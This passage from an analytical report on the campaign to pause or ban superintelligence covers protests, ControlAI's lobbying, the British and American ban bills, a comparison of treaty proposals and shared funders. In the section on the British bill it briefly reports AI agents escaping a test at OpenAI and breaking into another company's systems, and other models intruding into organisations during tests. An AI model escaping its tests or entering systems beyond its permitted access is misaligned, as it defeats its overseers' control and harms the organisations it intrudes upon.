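Trazzi's demand was easier for a company to meet than Reichstadter's. In a statement reproduced in *Hunger strike 2 this time in front of DeepMind*, Trazzi asked DeepMind's staff to do "everything in their power to stop the race" to more powerful general AI. A company could do much of that by publicly supporting a general stop, whereas Reichstadter wanted Anthropic to stop what it was doing regardless of what its competitors did.

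Neither company stopped. The following January, Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said at Davos that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries did the same. Lord Hunt, a Labour peer and former minister, cites the remark in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* but sees no sign of the companies arranging such a pause themselves. Hassabis's position is close to what Trazzi had asked for, but there is no good reason to credit the strike for it. Hassabis had signed the extinction statement more than two years earlier, and his condition left DeepMind free to continue.

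The three hunger strikers drew reporters to a cause that usually reaches the public through letters and interviews. But a hunger strike works mainly by shaming its target, and many people at the AI companies believe they are reducing the danger from AI by continuing to compete in developing it. Protesters have to persuade them that this belief is wrong before they can shame them.

### ControlAI's meetings with legislators

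ControlAI puts most of its effort into lobbying lawmakers and looks to the public to add pressure on them. Its staff brief legislators in person on the risk of extinction and ask them to support a campaign statement. The statement describes superintelligence as a national security threat and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems.

In just over a year to January 2026, ControlAI briefed over 200 parliamentarians and won public support from more than 110 in Britain. Miotti reported that by March the group had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices. Much of the recent growth came from Canada and Germany, where briefings had risen from about 50 to more than 100 in two months. In an article promoting his bill that autumn, Sobel put the number of British supporters at over 125.

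These are large numbers for a staff of fewer than fifteen, though they come from ControlAI and its allies. The British figure is easier to check than the others because the supporters are public. It also shows that the British campaign had slowed after its first year, perhaps because ControlAI was moving its effort to other countries.

The group's mailing list has more than 200,000 subscribers, about a quarter of them in Britain. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an analysis on the EA Forum, reports that the British subscribers sent over 10,000 emails to politicians and estimates that these directly won between five and ten parliamentary supporters. It concludes that the emails do not explain most of the recruitment, which leaves the meetings as the most likely cause. Emails from constituents may still help in a way the estimate does not count, by making legislators more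 willing to accept a meeting.

ControlAI also says its work led to two debates in the House of Lords and to hearings on superintelligence in the Canadian Parliament. Miotti testified at the Canadian hearings, as did Malo Bourgon of MIRI and Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of FLI. Lord Hunt's February 2026 article suggests what the briefings can achieve in Britain. In it, he mentioned ControlAI approvingly, repeated FLI's two conditions for lifting a ban, and argued that Britain should lead the negotiations because it had helped negotiate treaties on nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and landmines.

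Supporting binding regulation is a much weaker commitment than supporting a ban, and many of the 125 might be content with compulsory safety tests. ControlAI found out how many legislators would go further when it turned its campaign into a bill.

### The British bill

On 8 September 2026, Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted, in the House of Commons. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which gives an MP outside the government a few minutes to make the case for a new law. The bill would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence in the United Kingdom. It would also give the government powers to monitor and restrict "precursors", which Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) explains as resources or inputs that could help someone develop a superintelligence. The bill would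 also require the UK to work towards an international ban.

The timing helped. In July a large group of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a test at OpenAI and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had got into three organisations' systems during tests. According to Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*, Stuart Russell told a small audience in Westminster, either the evening before Sobel's speech or earlier that Monday, that AI could well cause a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, and that this was the best case without regulation. The same week a departing Anthropic engineer, Jacob Coxon, said that the people building superintelligence believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

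On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill and to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek an international agreement. The Next Web's *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (2026) reports that the group included 15 former ministers and members of the Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National parties, among others. That is a little over half the number who had supported ControlAI's milder statement, though the two lists may not fully overlap.

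The government refused to back the ban. On the day of Sobel's speech, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers were exploring narrower measures against risks to national security. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without the government's help, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described this one as unlikely to go much further. Sobel presented the bill mainly as a way to make ministers face the threat.

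MPs were due to debate the principle of Sobel's bill at its second reading on 13 November, but they probably did not reach it. Six days later, Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, was due to lead a debate on the risks of advanced AI. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) describes it as the first debate in the Commons chamber on regulating such systems, which it could not have been if MPs had already debated Sobel's ban.

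By the start of December, Burnham was using some of the campaigners' language without accepting their remedy. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he warned of a "dangerous tipping point" when AI systems begin to improve themselves without human direction, and promised to put AI at the top of the G20's agenda. He proposed four "guardrails": people should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers should be open about risks, independent experts should check their work, and the public should be able to trust that AI is a force for good. Read strictly, the first guardrail would rule out a superintelligence that nobody could control. But he proposed no ban or limit on training, and companies could agree to all four guardrails while continuing as before.

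ControlAI can fairly claim that it had a bill and a list of sympathetic legislators ready when the summer's incidents made AI a political issue. It is harder to know whether it changed what Burnham said, because he was also hearing from the AI Security Institute (the government's testing body) and the heads of the AI companies.

### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. Some early reports, including MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, wrongly described this as the bill's introduction. Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House bill, H.R. 10538, the next day. Sobel's bill was therefore the first of its kind to reach a parliament, although Sanders and Casar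 had announced theirs five days before him. ControlAI advised on the American bill but did not write it.

Sanders and Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause work on the most advanced AI systems below that level. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House bill generally defines an advanced system as one that took at least 10^25 operations to train, the same figure as PauseAI's. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust this threshold every year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or release one that was not already in use. If that summary is exact, companies also could not retrain a released model to correct a dangerous fault, unless the bill makes an exception.

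The pause would end once the new department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. PauseAI would make developers wait until they could guarantee safety, but the American pause could end without any progress on alignment. A government that favoured the industry could staff the department quickly and write lenient rules, and a hostile one could extend the pause for years by leaving posts empty.

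The ban on superintelligence, by contrast, has no condition for lifting it. As written, it is stricter than what FLI or MIRI propose, since both would allow superintelligence once it was safe. The penalties include up to 20 years in prison for a person and forced dissolution, or the "corporate death penalty", for a company.

How much the ban covers depends on the definition, and the sponsors seem to have changed theirs during September.

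| Source of the definition | What counts as superintelligence |
|---|---|
| Sobel's bill | AI that can seriously damage Britain's security because it is able to displace, subvert or otherwise defeat the human authorities |
| Sanders and Casar's first summary | AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so; or AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity |
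| Sanders and Casar's press release on introducing the bill | AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains; or AI able to destroy or disempower humanity |

The first summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would have covered human-level AI, and a prosecutor could have argued that it covered some products already on sale. The press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes something closer to FLI's idea of superintelligence but still broader, since "most domains" is a lower bar than FLI's "essentially all" cognitive tasks.

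Sobel's definition is based on what a system could do to the state, regardless of its intelligence. A court could understand this more easily than a comparison of intelligence, and it would cover a system that was brilliant at hacking and poor at everything else. But officials would have to establish that a system could defeat the authorities before it had done so. MIRI's drafters had the same problem with their own definition and addressed it by setting fixed limits on training. ControlAI relied instead on the powers over precursors, so the strictness of the British ban would depend heavily on how ministers used them.

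### The bill's chances and ControlAI's own preference

Neither American bill had become law by November 2026. The Senate bill was still in the commerce committee, and the House bill was in the government oversight committee. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described them as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of leading AI companies had endorsed the plan. One of them, a researcher on OpenAI's safety team, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that people should not be playing such games.

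The Democrats then won both houses in the midterm elections of 3 November. The next day Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the House bill's original backers, called for her party to put a pause and a superintelligence ban at the top of its agenda. Even with Democratic majorities, the sponsors would have to reintroduce their bills in January, because bills not passed by the end of a Congress lapse. President Trump, who opposes strict regulation, could also veto them. Voters did not clearly ask for a ban either. Many opposed new AI data centres on local ballots, but Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* attributes much of that opposition to electricity bills, noise and pollution.

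ControlAI would prefer a narrower American law than the one it advised on. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti says his group has shown its own draft to congressional offices of both parties. The draft would prohibit superintelligence but let other AI development continue, including for defence and economic competitiveness. Abroad, he wants a coalition of strong countries that ban superintelligence at home and use the West's control over AI chips to deter others from building it. He explicitly rejects a global regulator, which is central to PauseAI's plan.

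This is probably the better strategy for winning Republicans. Sanders had also proposed 50% public ownership of American AI companies, and a conservative who fears superintelligence may not want to help him. Miotti could point to Vice President J.D. Vance, who had told AI companies to stop if they were building Frankenstein. But a narrow ban, like FLI's, leaves companies free to train larger models until someone recognises the dangerous step. The pause in Sanders and Casar's bill avoids this problem while it lasts.

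In July a group of Republicans and Democrats in the US sponsored an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their increasingly autonomous systems. British lawmakers tried to add a similar requirement to a cybersecurity bill, but the government rejected it. Both measures are much weaker than MIRI's off switch because neither would stop anyone from developing new systems.

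### MIRI's part in protests and lobbying

In its May 2024 communications strategy, MIRI said that it was not investing in grassroots advocacy, protests or demonstrations because these did not suit its strengths. It was encouraged by other groups' progress with these methods, and some of its staff attended protests as individuals. It took the same view of work demonstrating frightening AI capabilities, which it appreciated but left to others.

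The decision made sense for an organisation with five communications staff and a long history of technical writing. But MIRI's plan depends on the pressure that protesters try to create. MIRI wrote in the same document that elected officials want to please their constituents, and that the more the public calls for regulation, the more likely it becomes. It asked its supporters to do less demanding things, such as talk to friends and family about the danger and vote with it in mind.

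Bourgon's testimony in Canada is a clear example of MIRI working alongside a lobbying group. ControlAI had got the legislators interested, and MIRI supplied a witness who could explain the technical argument. Both organisations also favour blunt language. ControlAI says that it informs lawmakers "without mincing words", and in 2024 MIRI complained that staff at unnamed groups agreed with it in private but said something weaker in public.

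In an online discussion, *PauseAI version of "signatories" on webpage*, a PauseAI volunteer admitted to sending people to the Center for AI Safety's list of signatories because PauseAI's own page of notable supporters was such a mess. The volunteer suggested a cleaner list, with footnotes showing whether each person had signed the extinction statement, FLI's pause letter or older appeals. Many of those people had never endorsed PauseAI's treaty, and signing the extinction statement committed them to much less.

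## Where MIRI's demands went further, tested on six cases

Applying the movement's five main texts to the same cases shows how much their commitments differed. The texts are FLI's 2023 pause letter, the Center for AI Safety's (CAIS) sentence on extinction, the October 2024 version of PauseAI's proposal, FLI's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, and MIRI's proposed halt. For the halt, the table uses the November 2025 draft treaty, because no other version is detailed enough to settle most of the cases. Yudkowsky's article in TIME was stricter on some points, which are noted below.

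"Forbidden" means the organisers wanted somebody to prevent the activity. "Allowed" means they set a limit and the case falls within it. "Silent" means their wording does not decide the case. Every case except the first falls within six months of the start, while FLI's pause is still in force.

| Case | FLI's 2023 letter | CAIS sentence | PauseAI's proposal | Statement on Superintelligence | MIRI's draft treaty |
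|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A run larger than GPT-4's, begun after seven months | Allowed | Silent | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| A secret military run of the same size | Silent | Silent | Forbidden | Allowed, unless it aims at superintelligence | Forbidden |
| A large data centre in a country outside the agreement | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Forbidden |
| A model short of superintelligence that can automate AI research | Forbidden for six months | Silent | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
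| A superintelligence whose safety case convinces most experts | Forbidden for six months | Silent | Forbidden | Silent on how many experts are enough | Forbidden |
| A small run made dangerous by better algorithms | Forbidden for six months | Silent | Forbidden | Allowed, unless it creates superintelligence | Run allowed, research behind it forbidden |

The CAIS column is the same for all six cases because the CAIS statement named a priority but proposed no action. Two signatories could agree that the risk of extinction from AI matters as much as nuclear war and still disagree about all six cases.

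### A larger run and a secret one

Suppose that seven months into a pause, a company starts a training run larger than GPT-4's. FLI had asked for at least six months and named nobody to decide on an extension, so the company could go ahead. It could also go ahead under the 2025 statement, provided that it was not building a superintelligence. PauseAI's proposal would stop the run because it exceeds 10^25 FLOP, unless someone could guarantee that the system was safe. The run would also be more than ten times over the limit in MIRI's draft. MIRI cites an estimate that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025.

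Suppose an army carries out the same run in secret during the first six months. The Future of Life Institute addressed its letter to AI labs but wanted the pause to include "all key actors". An army with enough chips might count as one, but FLI did not specify this, or whether a government that imposed a moratorium would also have to obey it. PauseAI does not mention armed forces either, but its limit covers all general-purpose systems and exempts only narrow ones, so the run would be illegal.

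In TIME, Yudkowsky ruled out exceptions for governments and militaries. He reasoned that if the United States began the moratorium, it would need to show China that it was not seeking an advantage, and a military exemption would suggest that it was.

The draft treaty has no military exemption from its training limits. But Scher and colleagues expect armies and intelligence agencies to resist monitoring of their data centres, so they would let sensitive sites use more automated checks and admit fewer foreign inspectors. They worry that other countries might find this unfair. This arrangement would also make inspections weakest where a government would most likely hide a forbidden training run.

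Treaty members could ask for a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site. If the Executive Council approved, the host country would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in, and meanwhile officials could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. The host would have a say in choosing the inspectors, and no country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. The host probably couldn't remove thousands of chips unnoticed in a day, but it could delete files. The drafters count on whistleblowers to reveal some of what inspections miss, since foreign intelligence services may not be able to see inside a military base.

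### A data centre outside the agreement

MIRI differs most sharply from the other groups on what to do when a country refuses to take part and builds a data centre large enough for a forbidden run. FLI wanted governments to track large pools of computing power, but neither its letter nor its later statement explains what they should do about a country that ignores them. PauseAI avoids the question by requiring every member of the United Nations to sign its treaty. That would leave almost no country outside, but the proposal has no rule for one that refuses.

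Yudkowsky thought such a plan could not work. In a note added to the article two days after publication, he wrote that if every country had to join voluntarily, the plan would not be viable even if many people suddenly decided they did not want to die, so a group of willing countries would have to act against the others. He conceded that most treaties bind only their signatories and that threatening a non-member in this way would be extraordinary.

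The draft treaty is somewhat more cautious than the article. Yudkowsky wanted states to consider an airstrike once they learned that an outsider was building a large cluster. Under the draft, states would also need credible evidence that the outsider was trying to build superintelligence, though an unauthorised training run above the limits would count as an attempt. A data centre that only ran existing models would probably not qualify as a target.

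Only member countries could own or operate chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, and they would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members. Non-members could rent computing power in a member country, under monitoring. Scher and colleagues hope these terms will persuade countries to join. They also promise more than the Non-Proliferation Treaty achieved, since India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and built nuclear weapons. The world has survived those exceptions, but MIRI does not think it would survive even one superintelligence.

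### A model that can automate AI research

A model could fall well short of FLI's definition of superintelligence and still do the work of an AI company's engineers. It might be hopeless at persuasion or military strategy but very good at designing experiments, writing code and finding better training methods. FLI's 2025 statement would let a company build this model. FLI's earlier letter would have stopped it for six months because it would be more powerful than GPT-4. PauseAI would stop it for the same reason until someone could guarantee its safety.

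MIRI regards preventing such a model as one of the main purposes of a halt. Scher and colleagues worry that AI systems could improve AI systems in a feedback loop and far exceed human ability within months or a few years. In 2025 they cited forecasters whose median dates for automated AI research ranged from 2028 to 2033. Their treaty aims to stop progress before anyone builds a system that can automate this research. Inspectors would check whether developers were training permitted models to do so, and could pause a training run that showed worrying abilities.

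Here the narrower ban seems to be a mistake if its supporters accept their own premise. Someone who thinks superintelligence could kill everyone should be very worried about a legal product that could design one quickly. A supporter of the statement could answer that using the model to create superintelligence would still be illegal. But enforcing that would require officials to supervise everything the model did, worldwide. The drafters think it is much easier to check whether someone is training a new model than to check what an existing one is working on.

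The draft treaty would have the same problem if such a model already existed when the treaty took effect, because its rules mainly cover training and people could keep running older systems.

### A safety case that most experts accept

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to build or use. Suppose a developer wants to build a superintelligence and four in five qualified experts accept its safety case. This would have made no difference during FLI's six-month pause, because the letter had no exemption for developers with good evidence. Afterwards, the developer would have had to follow protocols that made its systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt. A fifth of the experts would presumably still have doubts, but FLI did not say who would judge whether those doubts were reasonable.

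The 2025 statement is hard to apply. It requires a developer to have a broad scientific consensus and strong public support. The consensus does not have to be unanimous, and 80% of experts might be enough, but the size of the majority can be a poor guide to the risk. If the 80% who are convinced put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and the rest put it at 30%, the average is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 30%, or 6.8%, which is close to the 10% that Scher and colleagues call unacceptable.

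PauseAI would refuse permission, because safety is not guaranteed if a fifth of the experts doubt it. MIRI's standard of evidence is less strict. In its 2025 research agenda, MIRI said the halt should last until the field has "justified confidence" that it can resume without catastrophic risk, and the draft treaty mentions an established consensus about alignment methods. Neither phrase requires every expert to agree, so MIRI could be satisfied while PauseAI was still waiting for a guarantee.

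The draft treaty would still forbid the project, because a developer needs more than experts' agreement to start. The United States and China would first have to agree to relax the limits. Even then, they might allow only one project, under worldwide monitoring, which would exclude this developer however good its argument.

### A small run with better algorithms

In the last case, a new algorithm lets someone train a dangerous model, though not a superintelligence, with only 10^21 FLOP. A cluster of 16 H100 chips, the largest that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored, could train it in about 18 hours.

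PauseAI would forbid the run because its limit also covers models that their developers expect to surpass GPT-4. Its proposed international agency might also learn of the run in time to stop it. About 10^21 FLOP could train a model with three billion parameters on 55 billion tokens, and if the agency had to approve every model above a billion parameters, the developer would have to apply. FLI's letter would also cover the run for six months if "more powerful than GPT-4" refers to ability. If it refers to computation, as FLI suggested in its FAQ, the run would be far too small to count.

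Under MIRI's draft, by contrast, a run of this size would need no approval. The draft relies on its research ban to keep the algorithm from being developed. For larger runs it adds a list of permitted techniques, so a developer could not get permission to use an unlisted method in a run of 10^23 FLOP. If the algorithm became known anyway, the head of the treaty's technical body could lower the limits immediately for 30 days while the United States and China decided whether to keep the change. None of these measures would stop a secret run that finished overnight.

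PauseAI's rule is therefore stricter here than MIRI's, but it would require supervising a very large number of harmless models. MIRI's drafters preferred to leave small projects alone and restrict a much smaller group of researchers. If their research ban failed, they would have to adopt something like PauseAI's rule.

### Duration, exceptions and force

Only FLI's 2023 letter has a natural restart date. PauseAI's proposal, the superintelligence statement and MIRI's halt would all last until certain conditions are met, which could take decades. MIRI differs mainly in expecting it to take that long. In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, MIRI's Aaron Scher complained that some rival plans would leave only a couple of months to solve all the safety problems. The draft treaty calls for a review conference every three years, but the conference could not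 lift the restrictions by itself.

FLI's 2025 statement would prohibit only superintelligence, while FLI's letter and PauseAI's proposal would stop the training of systems above a certain level. MIRI would also control the chips needed for training, the factories that make them and research that could make those chips unnecessary.

MIRI's position on exceptions has softened. In 2023 Yudkowsky proposed only one exception, for biology, and was ready to give up even that. Under the draft treaty, the technical body could authorise even a run above 10^24 FLOP for medicine, self-driving vehicles, safety tests or other work that its head considered safe, unless the United States or China vetoed the decision. PauseAI is even more permissive towards specialised systems, which would not need an exemption.

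MIRI differed from the other groups on force partly by being more explicit about it. In another note to his article, Yudkowsky argued that every law and treaty ultimately rests on force, and that people who propose one should be honest about what enforcing it could involve. His argument also applies to the other groups' proposals. If a company defied the government moratorium in FLI's letter, the police would eventually have to shut down its computers. But only MIRI called for bombing a foreign country that never agreed to the rule, which is very different from punishing a company at home.

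### Where MIRI did not go further

MIRI's smaller fallback request, the off switch, would not immediately stop AI development. A government could count its chips, prepare emergency powers and set up a communication channel with the Chinese government while its companies trained larger models than ever. PauseAI asks individual countries to pause now, and in 2023 FLI wanted the labs to stop immediately. A politician who agreed to the off switch would therefore change less in the first year than one who agreed to either of those demands.

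MIRI's texts differ on the timing of a halt. According to Abecassis, MIRI and others have suggested "an immediate and decisive halt" at the frontier of general AI. In the 2025 research agenda, governments build the off switch first and halt "at some point in the future". The two are compatible if the agenda describes what MIRI thinks governments will do and Abecassis describes what they should do. MIRI wants governments to build the off switch in advance because it believes an eventual halt is the best way to keep AI from escaping human control. It adds that people who disagree about a halt should still be able to agree that humanity needs a way to stop.

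The treaty is also milder than it could have been. Yudkowsky had wanted to shut down all the large GPU clusters, whereas the treaty would allow them to run existing models and factories to keep making chips. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips and closing the factories. A country that left the treaty might then need a decade or more to rebuild the industry, which would give others time to intervene. They decided that monitoring would be good enough and that the world should keep the benefits of current AI.

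PauseAI recommends some restrictions on ordinary AI companies that are not in the treaty. It wants to ban training on copyrighted material and to hold developers liable for crimes people commit with their models, partly because these measures would slow the industry down.

MIRI wants a stricter ban on superintelligence than FLI does, but it is less opposed to superintelligence itself than some of FLI's supporters are. It wants humanity to build superintelligence one day, once people know how to do so safely. FLI's letter and statement leave room for the same hope, and Yoshua Bengio explained his signature in 2025 by describing what scientists must do to advance safely towards superintelligence. Two other signatories, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, called superintelligence completely unnecessary in quotations that Hardin collected for FLI, and Moore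 added that creating it would be immoral.

### Whether a superintelligence ban would become a halt

FLI's 2025 statement sounds much more moderate than MIRI's treaty. Much of that difference could disappear once a government tried to enforce the statement, because the government would need a way to recognise forbidden work before it succeeded. MIRI presents its treaty as an example of the agreement that advocates of prohibiting superintelligence are calling for.

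The drafters' best argument for this is a comparison with the international protocol that prohibits laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. Governments can apply that ban because designers know what their weapon is for, and an accidental blinding laser would not threaten humanity. But a company might create superintelligence without intending to, and nobody knows in advance which training run would do it, so a ban on superintelligence itself would come too late. Officials would need a limit somewhere below the dangerous level, and since nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities, they would probably have to set it in FLOP.

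Most of MIRI's other measures follow from that limit. To enforce it, governments would have to know where the chips were and how they were being used. They could not rely on owners to volunteer this information, because the United States and China would each suspect the other of hiding chips. Governments would also need a way to deal with countries outside the agreement. As algorithms improved, they would have to lower the limit or restrict research. Scher and colleagues expect that large improvements are possible, since present AI systems need far more data than people do to learn the same things.

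*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), written outside MIRI, proposes similar measures: limits on computation that would fall over time, emergency plans for halting development and a system of monitoring. It would ban human-level AI as well as superintelligence. This supports the view that the measures follow from the problem and not from MIRI's temperament, though agreement from people who already favour a cap on computation is not a very independent test.

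Critics of this argument can point to two less drastic ways of enforcing a ban, one of which is to make the stop conditional. The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, proposes a treaty under which countries would pause AI only when their AI safety institutes found that the risks had become unacceptable. Stuart Russell described the 2025 statement as a demand for adequate safety measures, which also suggests a conditional stop.

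MIRI objects that the institutes might not notice the danger in time. Scher and colleagues also think that a licence would mean little while nobody, including the regulators, knows how to align a superintelligence. The first objection is strong if a model could become dangerous suddenly, but if dangerous abilities appeared gradually, good tests might give enough warning. Even then, countries would need the means to stop quickly once the institutes raised the alarm, so a conditional treaty would require most of MIRI's off switch from the start.

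The other way is to enforce the ban only where that is fairly easy. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left underground nuclear tests legal because other countries could not easily detect them. Governments could similarly inspect the few hundred largest data centres and ignore small clusters and academic research. If superintelligence would at first need an enormous amount of computation, as many people expect, such a ban could work for some years with little intrusion. It would fail if a small training run could produce superintelligence, and that failure could be much worse than an undetected bomb test.

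The compute limit could also be set higher. MIRI's drafters chose 10^24 FLOP because they wanted a wide margin of safety. A less worried government could use the same inspectors to enforce a limit of 10^27, and most companies could continue much as before. So a serious ban would probably need MIRI's chip tracking, inspections and worldwide reach, but it would not have to stop frontier development on the first day or last for decades. Those choices depend on how close people think the danger is and how long they expect alignment to take.

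The distinction would be hard to maintain for long. With a fixed limit of 10^27 FLOP and no restrictions on research, models would keep improving every year without anyone breaking the rule. The government would eventually have to restrict research, lower the limit until it interfered with ordinary companies, or admit that the ban no longer prevented superintelligence.

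## Supporters, donors and staff the groups had in common

Groups that disagreed about what to stop, and for how long, often shared a donor, Jaan Tallinn. He co-founded FLI, joined the board of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), and gave money to MIRI and PauseAI. Such links could mean that the groups were really one campaign under several names, or that so few rich people took the risk of extinction from AI seriously that everyone working on it had to ask the same ones for money.

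### Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Much of Tallinn's giving goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has expert panels assess applicants and then recommends which grants he and a few other donors should make. The other donors have included Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The fund's public list of recommendations begins in 2019. The table adds up the recommendations for each group's own work.

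| Recipient | Years | Amount | Donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI | 2019–2020 | $640,000 | Tallinn, McCaleb and the fund itself |
| MIRI | 2020 | $883,000 | Tallinn, McCaleb and the fund itself |
| MIRI | 2024 | $54,000 | Tallinn |
| MIRI | 2025 | Up to $1,607,000, as a matching pledge | Tallinn |
| CAIS | 2023–2026 | $3,801,000, plus a matching pledge of up to $357,000 | Tallinn |
| CAIS Action Fund | 2023–2025 | $3,813,000 | Tallinn |
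| PauseAI's global and German organisations | 2026 | $1,535,000 | Tallinn ($1,055,000) and Moskovitz ($480,000) |

A matching pledge pays out only if the recipient also raises money elsewhere. ControlAI is not on the list, but the same donors could have given to it directly.

CAIS and its sister organisation, the Action Fund, received the most by a wide margin: $7.6 million, about two-thirds of it in 2024. Tallinn was on CAIS's board by December 2023, according to SCAI's *Jaan TALLINN* (2023), a profile for a Singapore conference on AI, so he helped govern an organisation he was also funding. This is common among nonprofits, but it is a much closer tie than a grant alone, because a board member can question the staff's plans and help choose who leads the organisation.

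MIRI depended on him far less. The $54,000 in 2024 was about 1% of its expected spending that year. MIRI had not run a formal fundraiser since 2019, and says that large gifts in 2020 and 2021, along with its reduced research programme, made one unnecessary. The 2025 pledge mattered more because it could cover roughly a quarter of that year's expected costs.

Totaling the fund's list by receiving charity gives a much higher figure for MIRI, because MIRI also accepts money on behalf of other projects. The largest of these is AI Impacts, which studies how AI might develop. Donors have given it about $1.7 million through the fund since 2019, including $162,000 from FLI in 2023. It also lists Open Philanthropy, the foundation that Moskovitz finances, among its supporters. AI Impacts ran the 2023 survey that MIRI's draft treaty cites on AI researchers' fears of an extremely bad outcome. The connection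 does not discredit the answers, which came from outside researchers, but the people who chose and worded the questions were closer to MIRI than a reader of the treaty might assume.

PauseAI's American branch had the most trouble raising money. In *AMA PauseAI US needs money*, Elmore (2024) wrote that she was caught off guard when the fund, which had earlier made her group several smaller speculative grants, gave it nothing in its main round. The group had only enough money to last until the end of the year. Two years later, the fund recommended about $1.5 million for PauseAI's global organisation, about two and a half times the $600,000 that PauseAI had given as its total resources since 2023.

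### FLI as a donor

The fund lists no grants to FLI after 2020, and FLI probably had little need for them. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it $665.8 million, according to Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*. The wiki is a secondary source, and the amount FLI finally received may differ from the gift's headline value. But even a tenth of that value would be four times MIRI's reserves at the end of 2024.

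FLI has since paid for other groups' work. It contributed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2023 and 2024 rounds, and $21,000 of this money went to CAIS. Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) records a $200,000 grant to Elmore's group to spread the message "Don't build powerful AI systems until we know how to keep them safe." This message goes further than the statement FLI itself asked the public to sign in 2025, which would prohibit only superintelligence.

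### What a shared donor shows

Tallinn's grants are good evidence that he, or the panels advising him, thought each group useful, but little evidence that he told any of them what to ask for. Through the same fund he also supported two organisations that don't campaign for a pause: the RAND Corporation's centre on technology and security policy, and METR, which measures what AI models can do. This range of recipients suggests he was not trying to finance a single demand.

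A donor can influence a group without giving it instructions. Staff who hope for another grant may avoid positions they expect the grant panel to dislike, and panels also decide which groups can afford to grow. The effect depends on how badly a group needs the money. At the end of 2024, a refusal left PauseAI US with a few weeks of funding, but one would hardly have affected MIRI.

Recommended grants to CAIS and its Action Fund fell from $5.1 million in 2024 to $1.1 million in 2025, then to $135,000 and a matching pledge in 2026, the year PauseAI got its first large award. This looks like a move towards groups that openly ask for a stop, but it could also reflect different panel members or a change in what each group applied for.

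Tallinn also gave money to people who comment on the movement. In 2024 he gave Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who defended both of FLI's appeals, an "unconditional gift" of $200,000. Mowshowitz had supported the pause letter a year earlier, so the gift cannot explain his view of it, but he was not a financially independent observer when he defended the 2025 statement.

### The readers of two online forums

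Many of the movement's supporters read LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites where people publish long essays and argue in the comments. LessWrong is the home of the rationality community, whose members try to reason more accurately and began worrying about AI long before the general public did. Many of its readers are programmers, researchers or students. MIRI's early community-building helped create this readership. Tallinn, McCaleb and the fund gave LessWrong about $1.7 million between 2019 and 2021.

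Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum want to use their money and careers to do as much good as they can, and AI is only one of the causes they consider. When PauseAI US asked for their votes in the forum's Donation Election, which decides how to divide a sum among charities, it named the Animal Welfare Fund as its main competitor. Readers also expect evidence. When MIRI posted its funding update there at the end of 2024, one pointed out that it gave barely any details of the year's work and asked why a donor should prefer MIRI to other groups. A member of MIRI's communications staff conceded that donors might reasonably wait for a proper appeal the following year.

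The groups found donors, recruits and informed critics on the same forums. This shared background makes agreement within the movement less impressive than it looks, because people who have read the same essays for a decade do not reach the same conclusion about superintelligence independently. The forums' readership was also far too small and unusual to influence a legislature, so each group had to find supporters elsewhere.

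### Whom each group tried to reach

CAIS approached people whose standing would make others take the danger seriously, including the heads of the leading AI companies. It also worked on matters of interest to officials. In 2024, one of Tallinn's grants provided $300,000 for research relevant to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that controls AI chip exports.

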